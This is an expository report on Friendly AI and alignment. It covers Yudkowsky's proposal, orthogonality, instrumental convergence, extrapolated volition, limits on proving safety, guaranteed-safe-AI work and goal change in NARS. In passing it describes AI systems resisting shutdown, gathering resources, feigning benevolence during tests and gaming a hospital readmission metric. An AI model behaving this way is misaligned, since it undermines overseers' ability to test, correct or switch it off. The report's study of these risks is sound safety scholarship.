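# Friendly AI as a Design Goal: Whether Friendliness Can Be Guaranteed, and How Far It Depends on Social Environment

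## What "Friendly AI" means and where the idea came from

"Friendly AI" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an advanced artificial agent that reliably acts for the good of humans. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term in 2001 and capitalises it to mark it as technical. A Friendly AI need not be warm or chatty, or have feelings. Because it must be reliable, a machine that flips a coin to decide whether to destroy humanity or prove a theorem is not Friendly, even if it ends up proving the theorem. Whether a system is Friendly depends on what its builders had good reason to expect of it.

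### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses its actions based on the results it expects, like a driver who takes another road after hearing about a traffic jam. Its goals are the results it steers towards. Writers on the subject often say that an AI "wants" something, meaning only that its choices tend to bring that thing about. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. If someone saves money to visit her daughter, the visit is a final goal and the money is an instrumental one. If her daughter sends her a ticket, she no longer has that reason to save.

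Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to handle the range of problems that humans handle, including new ones. Most adults who have never planned a wedding could work out how, but a chess program could not. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "superintelligence" as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. Such a mind would argue better than the best barrister and diagnose illness better than the best doctor. Following the AI researcher Shane Legg, MIRI defines "intelligence" as how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments, without specifying which goals.

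Self-modification means that a system changes its own workings. People do a little of this when they train themselves out of a habit. A program with access to its own code could go much further and rewrite the part that learns or the part that holds its goals. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that the machines it designed would then design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and Yudkowsky developed the idea of Friendly AI with this possibility in mind.

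### Yudkowsky's proposal

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI at or beyond the point where it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He defined Friendliness by outward behaviour and left open what mechanism would produce it; copying the human instinct for friendship was one option among many. Because he expected AIs to pass the human level quickly, he argued that designers should not rely on restraining an AI by force, or on its having limited intelligence or false beliefs, which it could outgrow. In his view, safety therefore had to come from the AI's goals.

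Before considering compromises, he described a perfectly Friendly AI as one that creates zero risk and needs no instructions for each situation. It would do the Friendly thing even if one of its programmers had described that thing wrongly, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them had. He imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. Given that goal by its programmers, a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would find out for itself which side produces fewer accidents and send the cars there, whatever its programmers had believed.

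Yudkowsky (2006) restated the idea in the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that was published in 2008 and became the usual reference. He uses "Friendly AI" for both a field of knowledge and its product, an AI created with specified motivations. He compares the makers of such an AI to civil engineers, who can design a particular bridge that they know will carry 30 tons, even though they cannot say whether an arbitrary heap of steel would. Similarly, AI builders do not have to predict what AIs in general will do. They have to find, among all the systems they might build, one that they can justifiably say will have good effects.

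Yudkowsky answered a common objection that any sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove whatever its makers had put there. He argued that being able to change one's motives does not create a motive to change them. For example, a person who cares about others would refuse a pill that made murder enjoyable. An AI might still make a mistake while rewriting itself, and to address this separate danger he drew on how engineers verify computer chips. They cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it leaves the factory, so they prove beforehand that the design is correct. A human guides the search for the proof, a theorem-proving program fills in the formal steps, and a simple checker verifies each one, so a proof of ten billion steps is as trustworthy as a proof of ten. An AI that could both invent large designs and verify them this way might stay "knowably stable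 in its goals" through a long series of changes to itself.

He offered this as one possible route but did not work it out. He argued mostly that the burden of proof lay with those who called Friendly AI impossible. They were making a claim about every possible design, he wrote, so a single counterexample would refute it. His counterexample was that some humans, who are also minds, are nice and wish they were nicer. This shows that a mind can be kind, but not that its kindness can be guaranteed, since kind people sometimes change.

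The friendly features also have to be in place early. *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary page on the Alignment Forum, sets the first deadline at the point when an AI can resist changes to its highest goals. After that, programmers may no longer be able to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky loosely divides these mistakes into technical and philosophical failures. A technical failure occurs when the system does not work as its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, it works as they intended, but they intended the wrong thing. For example, a programmer might make a favourite political system the AI's fixed goal and leave it no way to reconsider if people turned out to live badly under that system.

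The philosopher Colin Allen criticized the chapter in a commentary that accompanies Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a reprint of part of it. Allen found it hard to fault the advice to choose the right target and make sure that the system works outside the conditions of its tests, but he compared it to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He objected that engineers start from the machines they already have, and that the dangers of a system that reasons from explicit rules may differ from those of one that learns from the bottom up. His complaint is fair, because the chapter names a goal and says little about how to reach it. It also bears on whether friendliness can be guaranteed, since what one can promise about an AI depends on what kind of AI it is.

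### Why friendliness would not come by itself

Nobody would need to design friendly AI if intelligent machines were kind by nature. Yudkowsky thinks people expect kindness, or at least familiar motives, because they are used to predicting other humans by imagining themselves in their place. This works because evolution has made humans so alike. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the population. Only one individual in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, has the complete adaptation, so selection can do little to spread it. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everyone already has, which is why people in every known culture feel joy, fear and disgust. An AI does not share that ancestry. Yudkowsky's map of possible minds places all of humanity in a tiny circle, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

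Philosophers call the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently the orthogonality thesis. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom, then the directors of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explain that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal, so we cannot infer a planner's goal from its skill. They add that the supposed link between intelligence and goodness fails even among humans, since some clever people are immoral and some unintelligent people are thoroughly decent.

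One objection is that an intellect superior to ours in every field should also be superior in moral reasoning. Humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could surely see that turning the world into paperclips is not worthwhile. The usual answer is that an agent can work out what is moral and still pursue something else. That answer needs a further premise, which Yudkowsky included when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which parts of his case Caplan denied: "moral internalism is false". Internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the other statements too full of jargon to accept or reject. Yet the disagreement is about the claims stated in that jargon. If internalism is true, an AI that makes genuine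 moral judgements cannot be wholly indifferent to them, though it might still care more about something else.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. It supports the conclusion that there is "no special reason" to expect a superintelligence to share human values, as Petersen (2016) puts it in *Superintelligence as superethical* when summarising Bostrom's argument. The case that a superintelligence would be dangerous needs a second claim, known as instrumental convergence, which holds that very different final goals favour the same means. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, although nobody programmed either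 aim. MIRI lists self-protection, self-improvement and gathering resources among the means that help with nearly any goal. Muehlhauser and Bostrom note that even a machine whose only goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would have a use for the resources people need to live.

None of this requires an AI to be hostile. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman's critique of the programme in The New Atlantis, accurately reports that the programme's theorists find the vengeful robots of film childish. They worry instead about an AI that is indifferent to people. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) points out that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence for as long as humans could still destroy it, so good behaviour during tests would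 prove little.

The argument has since taken a stronger form, based on how developers now train AI systems. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines this version and sets out its steps as they appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In this argument, training rewards behaviour and leaves a system with whatever tangle of strange drives happened to produce it. A system with such drives would most want a world that humans would find worthless, and a superintelligent system could get what it wants. The older argument relied only on the possibility of alien goals, while this one relies on the claim that present training methods will produce them, which experiments can help test.

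### Friendly manners, and the word "alignment"

In the ethics of social robots, "friendly AI" has a different sense and refers to a machine's manner. In 2018 the German astronaut Alexander Gerst tested CIMON, a talking robot, on the International Space Station. CIMON kept playing music against his orders and told him he was being mean. Drawing on Aristotle's account of friendship, philosophers who discussed the case argued that companion machines should imitate enough of a friend's conduct, including an occasional reproof, to help their users practise the virtues. A machine that accepted every order like a slave might teach its owner bad habits, which the owner would carry over to people.

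A reply soon followed, arguing that the effect depends on the user. An astronaut of settled character will hardly change in either direction, but a child may learn from even the friendliest machine that being rude to it hurts nobody. And if robots take over the care of the old and the sick, people lose the chance to learn to give that care. Both sides were discussing how the behaviour of systems well short of AGI affects human character, whereas Yudkowsky asks how a powerful agent's goals affect human prospects. A machine can easily have one kind of friendliness without the other, since a charming assistant may work for a swindler and a curt traffic controller may save thousands of lives.

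From around 2015, researchers largely replaced the term "Friendly AI" with "alignment", the task of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what humans intend or value. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe the problem as ensuring that AI systems "are properly aligned with an appropriate set of values". The newer term is broader. It applies to a chatbot as readily as to a superintelligence, and it can apply to an AI that faithfully serves one person's intentions but does nobody else any good. The older term survives in philosophy, sometimes among critics of the idea. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects that humans under a benevolent superintelligence would live as its pets, however well it treated them.

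### Aiming at better values than our own

Even if designers could give an AI any final goal, they would still have to choose one. MIRI warns that a superintelligence would act on its goal as specified, whatever its designers intended. An AI with the goal of maximising human happiness, for example, might find it easiest to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. It could do this even if it understood perfectly well what its designers meant, because its goal could still be what they wrote down. Critics have replied that a machine that read the request so stupidly would not deserve to be called superintelligent, but this confuses understanding the designers' intent with having it as a goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that human values are too complicated to write down, and that an AI might have to learn them by observing people, asking them questions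 or even scanning their brains.

Yet present human values may be a poor target even for an AI that learns them exactly. Muehlhauser and Bostrom ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built such machines and made their own values the final goal. The machines would have kept slavery. We think we have made moral progress since then, and presumably our descendants will find things to condemn in us. An AI with our values fixed in it would hinder further moral progress. Letting its values change at random would be worse, since most changes are not improvements.

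In Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI starts from people as they are and works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were. It then acts where the answers agree. Yudkowsky and colleagues express one part of this as an instruction to act as humans would have directed the AI to act if they had known everything it knows. They relate the approach to "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state reached by adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. An AI with this goal built by the ancient Greeks could, in principle, have turned against slavery if the Greeks would have done so on fuller reflection.

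Muehlhauser and Bostrom say only that the approach "may be a productive solution", but they think the problem is urgent. If the software for general intelligence arrives late, there may already be enough cheap hardware to run many copies of it, and control could then pass suddenly from humans to machines. Keeping an AI off the internet would require humans to outwit a superhuman intelligence, and another team, perhaps a less careful one, would soon build its own. They also respond to a suggestion they attribute to the roboticist Hans Moravec, that we should welcome such machines as our "mind children" even if they replace us. They reply that machines built without careful work on their goals might do nothing but compute the digits of pi for the rest of time.

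In *Why friendly AIs won’t be that friendly*, Boyles and Joaquin (2020) reply that the proposal fails and that superintelligent machines, if they come, will not be very friendly. They criticize its reliance on counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would be true if things were different. Their first objection is that programmers would have to supply infinitely many of these, covering what people would value if they knew one fact, or another, or both, and so on. This is a problem for anyone who tries to write out the conditions, but less of a problem for an AI that learns to work out the answers itself, as humans do when they ask what a dead parent would have advised. Somebody must still decide which imagined improvements count.

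Boyles and Joaquin also hold that nobody can say what the better values are. A defender can answer that the procedure exists to find them, but then its designers could not independently check the result, and a faulty extrapolation would look to them much like a surprising moral discovery. I think Boyles and Joaquin's remaining objection is the deepest of the three. They argue that there is no clear link between the "if" and the "then", because someone who knew more would not necessarily value better things. A con artist who learns more psychology may just become better at deceiving people. Adding "wiser" to the list of improvements closes the gap, but only because being wiser already implies having the good values that the procedure was meant to discover.

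An AI could have an excellent goal and still fail to keep to it. Critics sometimes overstate what the Friendly AI programme claimed it could guarantee on this point. Yudkowsky and colleagues concede that no one can guarantee how an agent's dealings with the world will turn out, but they hope to guarantee what the agent tries to do. Someone who inspected Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not have learned that it would win, but might have seen that it searched for winning positions. They think such a guarantee could extend to how the agent rewrites itself, because code runs on almost perfectly deterministic chips. Keiper and Schulman, in The New Atlantis, think that no guarantee of friendly behaviour will ever be possible, because better software cannot resolve ethical difficulties. The AI researcher Pei Wang instead rejects the programme because of how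 he believes any intelligent system must learn. The rest of this report is about whether anyone can guarantee that an AI will be friendly and, if nobody can, what its friendliness depends on.

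## What it would take for an AI to be absolutely friendly

Promises that an AI will be friendly can differ in three ways. A promise may cover what the AI tries to do or what happens to people as a result. It may hold with certainty or only with high probability. It may cover the AI only as its builders deliver it, or also after years of further learning. An AI is absolutely friendly if it is friendly with certainty, in every situation and after any amount of learning. In the strongest sense, this includes results as well as aims, so nobody ever comes to harm through the AI.

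Suppose a doctor wants only to help her patients. She prescribes a common antibiotic to a man who has never taken it, and he dies of an allergy that neither of them knew about. She could still truthfully promise that she means well, but to keep a promise of good outcomes, she would have needed to know every relevant fact about every patient. Refusing to prescribe anything would not have helped, since other patients would then have died of infections.

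In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), an exchange of letters, Wang makes the same point about machines. He holds that an intelligent system must work with insufficient knowledge and resources, so it has to act without all the facts, time or memory that a problem requires. Even if people agreed on an AI's goals and could enforce them, he argued, it could do damage in a new situation out of ignorance. Muehlhauser replied that the more a system knows, the more confident we can be that it will succeed. If a superintelligent machine's only goal were to finish Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, we could be "pretty confident" that it would. That is still only a probability, and a patient's body is less predictable than a video game. No agent that lacks some of the facts can be absolutely friendly in the sense that concerns outcomes.

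The Friendly AI programme can accept this, because Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to guarantee only what an AI tries to do. Such a guarantee covers how the AI's program chooses among actions, given the information it has. It is still demanding if it has to hold forever, because an agent's aims can change. A young doctor may be honest when she qualifies but, after twenty years of gifts from a drug company, prescribe to please the company. Wang accepts that one might guarantee the safety of a system whose goals, knowledge and resources never changed, but he thinks such a system would be no more intelligent than an ordinary computer.

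### Proofs and the world

Wang argued that logic and probability theory cannot make it certain that an AI will be friendly, because how an AI will behave in the world is an empirical question. People who want certainty about a program usually look to mathematical proof, but Wang wrote that only theorems "can have proved correctness". An empirical conclusion can at best have strong evidence behind it.

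Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, use an example for another purpose that also shows the difference between proving that an output stays within limits and proving that it is correct. A program reports how confident it is that a picture shows a cat. Nothing in its training stops it from reporting a confidence of 1.3, which is not a valid probability, so its builders pass the answer through a function that converts every number to one between 0 and 1. They can then prove that the program will never report 1.3, but they cannot prove in the same way that there is a cat in the picture, because no axiom connects the pixels with cats.

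Even a proof about software assumes that the hardware works as the prover's model describes. Yudkowsky and colleagues based their hopes partly on computer chips being almost perfectly deterministic. But Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines that ran them. These attacks succeeded even though the proofs were correct, because the proofs described an idealised machine.

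### Rice's theorem

There is also a limit on what anyone can prove about programs, even on an ideal machine. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. "Never orders a lethal dose" is a behavioural property, while "has fewer than a thousand lines" concerns only the program's text. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

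Melo and colleagues give an informal proof, which runs as follows for the property of never ordering a lethal dose:

- Suppose someone has a procedure V that always gives the right answer about every program.
- Write a program M that contains a copy of V and can read its own text. This is possible, because a running program can copy itself from the computer's memory.
- When M starts, it runs V on M's own text. If V reports that M is safe, M orders a lethal dose. If V reports that M is unsafe, M answers "no drug" to every request.
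- Either way, V's report about M is wrong. So V does not always give the right answer, and no such procedure exists.

They compare V to a library catalogue that states, for every book, whether its author will write a sequel. One author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what the entry states.

Watching a program run cannot prove that it will always be friendly either, because a program that has done no harm so far may do some later. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Real computers have finite memory, so a larger computer could in principle examine all their possible states. But a machine with one megabit of memory, far less than a phone has, can be in about 2^1,000,000 states, which is too many to examine in practice.

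Writers sometimes overstate what such theorems imply. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that AI systems expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. It bases this on Turing's result and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But a laptop is expressive enough to run any program that fits in its memory, and people can still predict what its calculator will do.

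### Programs built to be checked

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that answers "no drug" to every request never orders a lethal dose. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, denies that anyone can fully control advanced AI, but accepts that one can verify a tic-tac-toe program line by line. The program M in the proof exists only to defeat V, and nobody who wants a safe dispensing machine has to build it. Yudkowsky made the same point with his bridge example.

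Melo and colleagues develop this reply. They propose starting with a few simple components that have the desired property and a few ways of combining them that preserve it. Every system built from these also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. They conclude that builders should design an AI to be aligned from the start, since no general test can determine whether an arbitrary finished AI is aligned.

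Melo and colleagues also want every AI to halt, meaning that it reaches a final state after a limited number of steps. A neural network that passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers always does this. If the input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs, but in practice there are far too many. For a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots, the number of possible inputs has more than 3,000 digits. They therefore recommend filtering every output through a second program, the judge. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives a stock answer that the judge accepts. One can then prove that every output satisfies the judge without knowing anything about the network except that it halts.

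Someone still has to write a judge that recognises harm, and Melo and colleagues admit that this is the main difficulty. Their judge also looks at one output at a time, whereas AI agents run a model in a loop, and a series of doses that look harmless individually can add up to a lethal one. Loops also bring back the possibility that the system never stops. Melo and colleagues would end them with a counter, or by subtracting from the AI's reward a penalty that grows with time until stopping is always the better choice. A counter works whatever the AI's goal is, but the penalty works only if the AI pursues the reward its builders specified, which is one of the things they would need to prove.

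A system that rewrites itself raises a harder problem. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint that responds directly to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that one can check a single finite system, though this may take impossibly long. He then considers a rule, Φ, that turns each program into its successor. If programs that behave alike always have successors that behave alike, then whether a program stays safe after a rewrite depends only on its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies. In that case, if Φ turns even one safe program into an unsafe one, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour no longer changes, and he says such a system is no longer general.

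This conclusion goes further than his theorem, because engineers may be able to choose a Φ that never makes a safe program unsafe. For example, a dispensing program might revise its medical advice every night but be unable to alter its last few lines, which cap every dose. Although each version behaves differently from the one before, one can prove that they all stay within the cap, because the first version does and no revision changes those lines. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up some generality. The dispute then depends on whether general intelligence requires the ability to rewrite everything about oneself, which humans lack even though they are generally intelligent. However, a fixed cap guarantees little, because the program could still persuade a nurse to give the patient more from another cupboard.

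### Yampolskiy's further grounds

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", which will never be completely safe. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that there is no such thing as partial safety where human extinction is at stake. He bases his argument on the limits on verification, disagreement about values, and the fact that security systems fail.

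He quotes a definition by Worley, on which an AI is aligned with a person over a set of choices if U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) always implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y), where U_H and U_A are the values that the human and the AI attach to each choice. The AI must therefore rank y at least as high as x whenever the human does. If the "human" is humanity as a whole, there may be no such values to match. Suppose three siblings have to choose where their dying mother should go. Ann ranks home first, then the hospice, then the hospital. Ben ranks the hospice first, then the hospital, then home. Cara ranks the hospital first, then home, then the hospice. Two siblings prefer home to the hospice, two prefer the hospice to the hospital, and two prefer the hospital to home. No values assigned to the three places can match all of these majority preferences, and whichever place an AI chose, two of the siblings would have preferred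 another.

This rules out any guarantee that an AI will do what humanity wants, at least where people disagree in this way. It does not rule out narrower guarantees about things people agree on. For example, all three siblings agree that the AI should not poison their mother.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that every security system eventually fails, which they call the "Fundamental Theorem of Security". They infer this from past failures. Thieves have picked locks, prisoners have escaped from the most secure prisons, and hackers have broken into every kind of computer. Most organisations can survive an occasional failure, but a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to recover. The "theorem" is a generalisation from experience, and no evidence could count against it, because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker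 tell anyone whose system has not failed to wait longer. It is still a good reason for caution about proofs, which cover only the attacks that somebody thought to include in the model.

They also point out that making an AGI safe resembles making a particular human safe, which people have not achieved in thousands of years of law, education and religion. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody wrote humans' "source code" or could read it. They answer that we could in theory change a human's design through DNA, but nobody has tried to produce a safe person that way.

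In his later paper, Yampolskiy tries to show that controlling AI is strictly impossible, as a consequence of stated axioms, and not just that nobody can see how to do it. Only his mathematical results are strict in this sense, and they concern what holds for all programs at once. He also observes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, which is true but leaves the question open. His case justifies refusing to claim certainty about a superintelligence that rewrites itself, but that is a more modest conclusion than impossibility.

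### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nonetheless want guarantees, of the kind engineers can give for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers came to understand the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Bridges can still fail, but people cross them without fear.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will not. For a self-driving car, the world model would include the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, and the specification would be a ranked set of rules about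 collisions and lawful driving. Monitors in the car would check whether conditions still matched the model and, if not, hand control to a simpler backup system.

Such a guarantee is only as reliable as its world model. In a simple case described by Dalrymple and colleagues, if a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the AI will meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and the proof covers 1,000 steps, that minimum is about 37%, even if the proof contains no error.

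One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI could carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model. This shows that a good model is possible, but people must also be able to understand it before they can trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the verifier could check that the AI is safe for every human action in a wide range, rather than predict what each person will do. But the wider the range, the less the AI may do. For example, a car that had to allow for every pedestrian to leap in front of it at any moment could hardly drive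 at all.

The specification poses a similar problem. "Harm" is vague, so builders often replace it with something they can measure. An AI planning hospital care might be told to reduce the number of patients who return within a month, which it could do by treating people well or by making it hard for them to come back. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this kind of failure as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The better an AI is at planning, the more precisely the specification has to match what people mean.

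Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that check those guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that he had stopped a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall (a program that controls traffic between computers) with a proof that covers every case, not just those tested.

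In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs, and will apply them first to cybersecurity. It has retreated from guaranteeing the conduct of AI systems in general towards guaranteeing particular things that they help to build. A firewall is a sensible place to begin because it is much easier to specify what a firewall should do than what a friendly AI should do. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans still have to examine.

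### Safety from the AI's own reasoning

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, propose dropping human values as the target. They expect an AI's alignment with those values to fade as it develops, while its ability to reason should only improve. If good reasoning were enough to produce decent conduct, an AI would become safer as its reasoning improved.

They rely on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that any agent with purposes contradicts itself unless it respects the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own. In outline, an agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it has purposes. Other agents have purposes too, so it must grant them the same right. In 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller put the argument into formal logic and checked it with a theorem-proving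 program.

This check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as formalised, but not that the premises are true. A critic can still doubt that needing freedom gives an agent a right to it. An AI would also have to recognise humans as agents with purposes and understand their well-being roughly as humans do. Kornai and colleagues themselves suggest that beings who could restart from a backup copy might care much less about the prohibition of murder. An AI that reasoned about human deaths on that basis could be consistent but unfriendly.

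The AI's reasoning would also have to govern what it does, so the dispute over moral internalism comes up again. Kornai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with someone who knows she should not eat a slice of cheesecake, and they recall David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions. Their proposed AI would combine a theorem prover with components that pursue drives, and they do not yet know which should control the other. They propose to try different arrangements in a closed environment where the AI can only prove theorems. If the drives were stronger, the AI could print Gewirth's argument without error and still act against it.

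### The arithmetic of high probability

If nobody can offer certainty, a very small risk might seem almost as good. How small it has to be depends on how often the AI acts. Let p be the probability that a single decision goes badly wrong. The probability that it does not is 1 − p, and the probability that n independent decisions all avoid disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

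1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is 63%. With a rate of one in a billion, the chance falls to 0.1%. But if an AI service made a billion decisions a day at that lower rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% each day.

By the same formula, a clean record is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and a 5% chance of driving about three million. They also point out that the result might not last, because other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

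All these figures assume that failures are independent. Engineers often try to make them so. If two components each fail at most once in a thousand times, and they fail independently, both will fail at most once in a million times. A car may use both a camera and a laser scanner to detect obstacles because fog and glare affect them differently. A second copy of the same program offers much less protection, because it will usually make the same mistake when given the same input.

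Suppose a million copies of one AI are at work, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail that day, and practically no chance that ten will. Now suppose they all share a flaw, and a single event triggers it in every copy. All of them then fail together on one day in a million, on average, and none fail on other days. Both cases average one failure a day, but they differ in how much harm they do. A hospital can cope with one bad prescription a day, but no country could cope with a million on the same morning. For copies that share a flaw, the formula for independent failures overstates the chance that at least one will fail and greatly understates the chance that they all will.

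Human doctors make mistakes too, but they trained in different places and seldom all make the same one. An attacker who finds a request that misleads one copy of an AI can send it to the other copies. Because the attacker chooses the request deliberately, a failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to the attacker's chance of success. The formula also treats p as constant, but if an AI keeps learning, each new experience may make its next mistake more or less likely.

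## How goals change in a system that learns

Experience can change an agent's methods without changing its goals, and a guarantee about what an AI tries to do fails only if experience changes the goals too. Wang argues that experience will change the goals of any intelligent system, because such a system has to produce new goals as it learns and can't keep track of why it produced them.

### Intelligence with too little knowledge and time

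In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment under insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that is intelligent in this sense lacks some of the facts, time or memory it needs, and it must cope with information of any kind, including information that contradicts its beliefs. A paramedic at a road accident, for example, does not know the injured driver's medical history and has no time to look it up. Her next call may also be unlike any she has had before, so she relies on experience, knowing that it may mislead her.

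A payroll program also has limited memory, but its programmers gave it all the rules its task requires and enough time to apply them. It never has to adapt, so Wang does not count it as intelligent. He also excludes AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, but it has unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it.

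Muehlhauser preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use resources efficiently to achieve goals. This definition covers both AIXI and Wang's systems, and he expected instrumental convergence in both. Wang replied that so broad a notion supports only trivial conclusions, and that most of what Muehlhauser had written about AIXI did not apply to machines with limited means. Neither definition determines what people will build, but any real AGI will have finite memory and will meet problems its makers did not foresee, so Wang's condition will apply to it to some degree. The degree matters because a machine with plenty of memory can keep records that one with less memory has to discard.

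### Goals in NARS

Wang's own design is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). *DriftScript* (2026), which describes a programming language for NARS agents, explains that the system is "non-axiomatic" because its logic treats all knowledge as tentative. Wang's *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (2010) presents the design as a model of how any system should reason under his condition, with human intelligence as a special case.

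People give NARS its original goals, and it derives other goals by combining a goal it already has with a belief. If its original goal is to make a visitor comfortable and it believes that fresh air does this, it can derive the goal of opening a window. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang argues that a system needs derived goals because no single action can achieve anything as complex as surviving or serving people. Programmers fix the steps of an ordinary program in advance, but NARS derives its steps from whichever belief it happens to be considering, so the same original goal may lead to different derived goals on different days.

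When NARS derives a goal, it adjusts the desire-value of the desired event, which measures how far the event would contribute to all the system's current goals. It does not act on the derived goal immediately, because the action might defeat a more important goal. For example, opening the window might blow the visitor's papers onto the floor. NARS combines the support an event gets from different goals, and pursues the event only if that support is strong enough and there seems to be a way to bring the event about. Once NARS observes that the window is open, it greatly reduces the desire-value of opening it.

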